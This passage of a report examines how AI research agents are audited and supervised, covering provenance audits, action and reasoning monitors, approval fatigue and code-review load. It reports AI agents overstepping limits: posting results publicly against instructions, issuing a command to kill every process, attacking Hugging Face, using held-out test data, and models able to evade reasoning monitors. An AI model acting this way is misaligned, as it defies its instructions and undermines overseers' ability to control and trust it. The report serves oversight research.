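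ReAgent also raised many false alarms. Its published scores imply that it flagged 39 projects for a mismatch between paper and code and was wrong about 16 of them. It reached the right verdict on both the code and the numbers in 70.8% of projects, twice the rate of Codex running on the same model.

A failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could produce only 30.66 because the file meant to hold the trained model contained a web page. ReAgent correctly marked the check as blocked. Such obstacles are common. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that 83% of the research systems it surveyed release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and logs needed to repeat a run exactly.

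An auditor has an easier job when the research system keeps good records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the state of a project after every step, so that a separate audit agent can return to any point and repeat the work. With these records, an auditor scored 96.5% on F1 when looking for errors that the researchers had inserted. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. The audit agents also found a real fault, where the system had used test data while developing a model. The team restored an earlier state, blocked access to the test data and repeated the affected research.

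### What a perfect provenance audit would miss

Even if the transport officer's agent had correctly reported an 11% fall in injuries, none of these methods would reveal its unfair comparison of streets. Both Shen and colleagues and Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since their methods test only whether the files support a number. Running the code that lost 184 eyes again would likewise give the same wrong count. (The tracing program would not even look at it, because it skips whole numbers.)

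A provenance audit can also miss selective reporting. If an agent runs 100 specifications and reports only the most striking estimate, that estimate can still be traced to the run that produced it.

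## Monitoring during the run and the work of human reviewers

An audit after the run can find a mistake only once the agent has built on it, but someone who watches the run can step in sooner. They can monitor the agent's actions, its intermediate results and its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers). Long runs produce more actions and reasoning than most people will read, so software reads most of it, while a person can look at intermediate results at a few set points.

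### A wrong exclusion rule

The transport officer's agent dropped every injury record without map coordinates, although the police had stopped recording coordinates for minor injuries in 2022. Suppose this removed 3% of the records from each year up to 2021 and 40% from each later year. Even if the true number of injuries never changed, the cleaned file would show a fall of about 38%.

An action monitor checks each command before it runs. In research, it can stop an agent from opening held-out test data, overwriting the raw files or publishing results without permission. It needs a list of what is off limits, but no understanding of the analysis. Such a monitor would allow the agent's exclusion rule, because the agent has permission to read the file and saves the cleaned table in its own folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from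 0 to 10 on which a fully reversible action inside the local workspace scores 0. The exclusion rule would score 0, even though it could affect the city's decision on speed limits.

According to Anthropic, monitoring an agent's actions adds only a small number of tokens (units of text) per action. False alarms add further overhead, since each one makes the agent look for another route or interrupts the user.

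A monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch problems the agent has noticed itself. The agent with the broken energy forecast wrote that its headline finding was uninterpretable, and a monitor looking for such remarks could have paused the run before the figure reached the abstract. But the agent in the transport case would probably write that it needs coordinates to match injuries to streets, so it must drop records without them. That reasoning is sincere and sounds sensible, and it would contain no doubts for a monitor to catch because the agent doesn't know about the police form.

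Reading large amounts of reasoning also takes a lot of computing. METR (2026) estimates that it used about $400,000 in model credits to investigate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Routine monitoring of one analysis would cost far less, but the cost rises with the amount of text.

A checkpoint after the cleaning could catch the exclusion rule if it shows the share of records removed in each year. With about the same number of injuries each year from 2016 to 2024, the rule removes 15% of records overall, which could pass for ordinary missing data, but the yearly share jumps from 3% to 40%. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. In data analysis, arriving late is a smaller problem than getting the wrong evidence, because the agent can restore the rows at any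 point before the report goes out.

Checkpoints take human time and leave the agent idle until someone responds, which can mean hours if it finishes cleaning the data overnight. Software could handle this particular check by stopping the run whenever one year loses more than, say, 10% of its records, but somebody has to think of that rule first. Approving the plan doesn't replace checkpoints, because in the eye study the code often departed from the plan.

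### OpenAI's monitoring of long runs

Developers have built their monitors mainly to catch broken rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company monitored a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, it posted results publicly although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model.

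OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Its new monitor follows the run as it develops. If it detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of what it had done.

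OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it took effect. The same command could have destroyed days of work on a machine running experiments, so the low rating seems to depend partly on luck. OpenAI gives no counts, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the test can't be used to calculate what share of misaligned actions the safeguards catch. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

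On the day OpenAI published this account, it found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If that is right, the main problem was that OpenAI had a suitable monitor but was not using it on those runs.

The report's action plan calls for more oversight through chain-of-thought monitoring. In August, OpenAI said it was devoting significantly more computing power to this monitoring to intervene more quickly. Fortune (2026) adds that the company now watches its agents' tool use and actions more closely.

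In September, the reasoning itself became harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the written reasoning what a model is doing. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but this finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

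Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has deployed Astra with additional monitoring of its reasoning, but reading more of that reasoning may not make up for it being less informative. The lost information matters for research even if no model tries to deceive anyone, because an agent's written doubts are among the few early signs of a bad analysis.

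### How people supervise agents

A person who has to approve every action tends to stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment gives stronger evidence.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

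The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why automatic review is now the default in its product. The comparison does not include how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and it is even less informative about errors of analysis. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, while a wrong exclusion rule looks like routine data cleaning. People would probably do no better at spotting such a rule, and the classifier isn't designed to detect it.

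People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automatic review, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

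The group with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. The results imply that step-by-step approval blocked about 60% and automatic review about 54%. The rules themselves rarely determined whether an action went ahead, since participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

The gap between 60% and 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of everyday actions and judged only 18, more than a third of which were bad. People look harder when they keep finding problems. A long data analysis is more like Anthropic's experiment, with one serious mistake among dozens of routine steps.

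Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect a change of mind, but a plan at least gives users something they can judge.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). An officer who knew about the police form could make such a correction, but only if she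 saw the agent drop the records.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs and changed files, and were less sure how the agents made decisions and used data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent, and often cannot keep up.

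Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming work partway through to confirming it only at the end. This preference suggests that people will accept checkpoints, but it isn't evidence that checkpoints catch more errors.

No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted errors people catch in an agent's data analysis during the run. The closest evidence is the human review of 40 analyses in the study by Miao and colleagues, but those reviewers saw only a summary of the finished work.

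### When output doubles and reviewers don't

At software companies, agents are already producing more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output, measured by the number of pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews.

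| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, though the team's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46. The company also had more active developers, so total output rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

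The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and with more reviewers, the total number of commented changes rose by roughly two-thirds. But people approved most of the extra changes they reviewed without commenting, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A smaller share of changes therefore received written feedback, though reviewers did not necessarily pay less attention, because they can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

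The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that counting reversals leaves out many defects and problems that appear later.

The finding about review load should apply to research too, because agents can multiply the number of analyses much faster than institutions can train people to check them. The reassuring result about reversals applies less well, because faulty software often fails a test or annoys a customer and somebody then repairs it, whereas a wrong hazard ratio can remain in a published table for years without anyone noticing. Research also starts with less checking of code, since colleagues at this company had reviewed 89% of changes, while peer reviewers in research usually read the paper and not the code. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets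 and many new codebases, which He and colleagues regard as unusually favourable to AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public AI research code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused much of it. For the group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their existing habits explain part of the difference.

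Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that larger and more numerous AI-written changes can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review found it no easier to keep up. Most reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more submissions and saw low-effort AI-written work from newcomers as a source of pressure.

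### Social scientists who use coding agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March. While 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Almost all agent users (97%) had AI write code for data analysis, where silent errors are hardest for a reader to see.

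Agent users had posted about half a working paper more over the previous six months than non-users in the same field and at the same career stage, or about 75% more, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. If agents caused the difference, the extra work is reaching readers before any referee has seen it. But productive researchers may have adopted agents first, and papers begun with an agent may not have had time to reach a journal. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that should help separate these explanations.

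The survey probably overstates use, because it recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude, Anthropic's own product. It also measured only the quantity of work. Respondents seemed to worry about quality, since 70% were more optimistic about AI's effect on producing publishable papers than about its effect on social science as a whole.

Junior researchers were the most likely to use agents. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Many people who supervise analyses made by agents may therefore have little experience of how agents fail.

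### Disclosure and log rules

Readers can't tell how much supervision an analysis had unless the paper explains it. Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for AI-led research, required every paper to describe how people and AI had worked together at each stage, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. Most journals and conferences instead ban AI systems as coauthors and prohibit peer reviewers from relying on AI. A ban on AI authorship keeps a person responsible for the paper, but readers still can't tell from it which steps that person checked.

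One project at the conference shows why such detail is useful. Min Min Fong, an economist on a team studying towing fees in San Francisco, checked the original source and discovered that the AI kept giving the wrong date for the start of a fee waiver. In a study that compares outcomes before and after a policy, a wrong date can put months of data in the wrong period. Readers would learn much more from "A person checked the policy dates against the source" than from "AI assisted with the analysis".

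A disclosure is the authors' own account, so it works best with a log that someone can check. Luo and colleagues propose requiring such logs, which would need software that saves the records automatically, since nearly all the agents' submissions in *Into the Unknown* had inadequate files or records.

### Checking every step or only the consequential ones

The best argument for checking every step is that nobody knows beforehand where the mistake will be. The exclusion rule looks routine, so a reviewer who skips routine steps will miss it. Step-by-step approval also did best in Yan's experiment. This approach makes sense when there are few steps and a mistake can't be undone, as in the operation on the mouse.

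In a long run, fatigue changes the calculation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants systems to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, and that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If a run asks for several hundred approvals, almost all of them come after the fiftieth, when testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. A fresh reviewer caught about 17%. Checking a few selected steps therefore finds more errors if the share of all serious errors that falls within those steps is above

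$$\frac{0.05}{0.17} \approx 0.29$$

or about 29%. The rates for errors of analysis may be quite different, but selective checking can clearly win without covering everything.

Choosing which steps need human approval is therefore crucial, and the usual definition of "consequential" suits research poorly. Permission systems mostly flag actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own files. In a sample of nearly a million actions by Claude-based agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A system that required approval only for irreversible actions would almost never interrupt a data analysis.

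In research, a step is consequential if it could change the answer. The officer could ask the agent to stop whenever it excludes records, combines datasets, defines an outcome or picks a comparison group, and to show the counts by year and type of injury each time. There would be perhaps five or ten stops in a run, few enough for the officer to read each one properly. Software could also recompute the main estimate with and without each exclusion and flag any large change.

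The software could hide the direction of the change, much as ForkSCOPE hides results during a review, and let her decide from the police form whether those records belong in the data. She could also review a few randomly chosen steps from the rest of each run. If she finds serious mistakes in those steps, her list of stops is too short.
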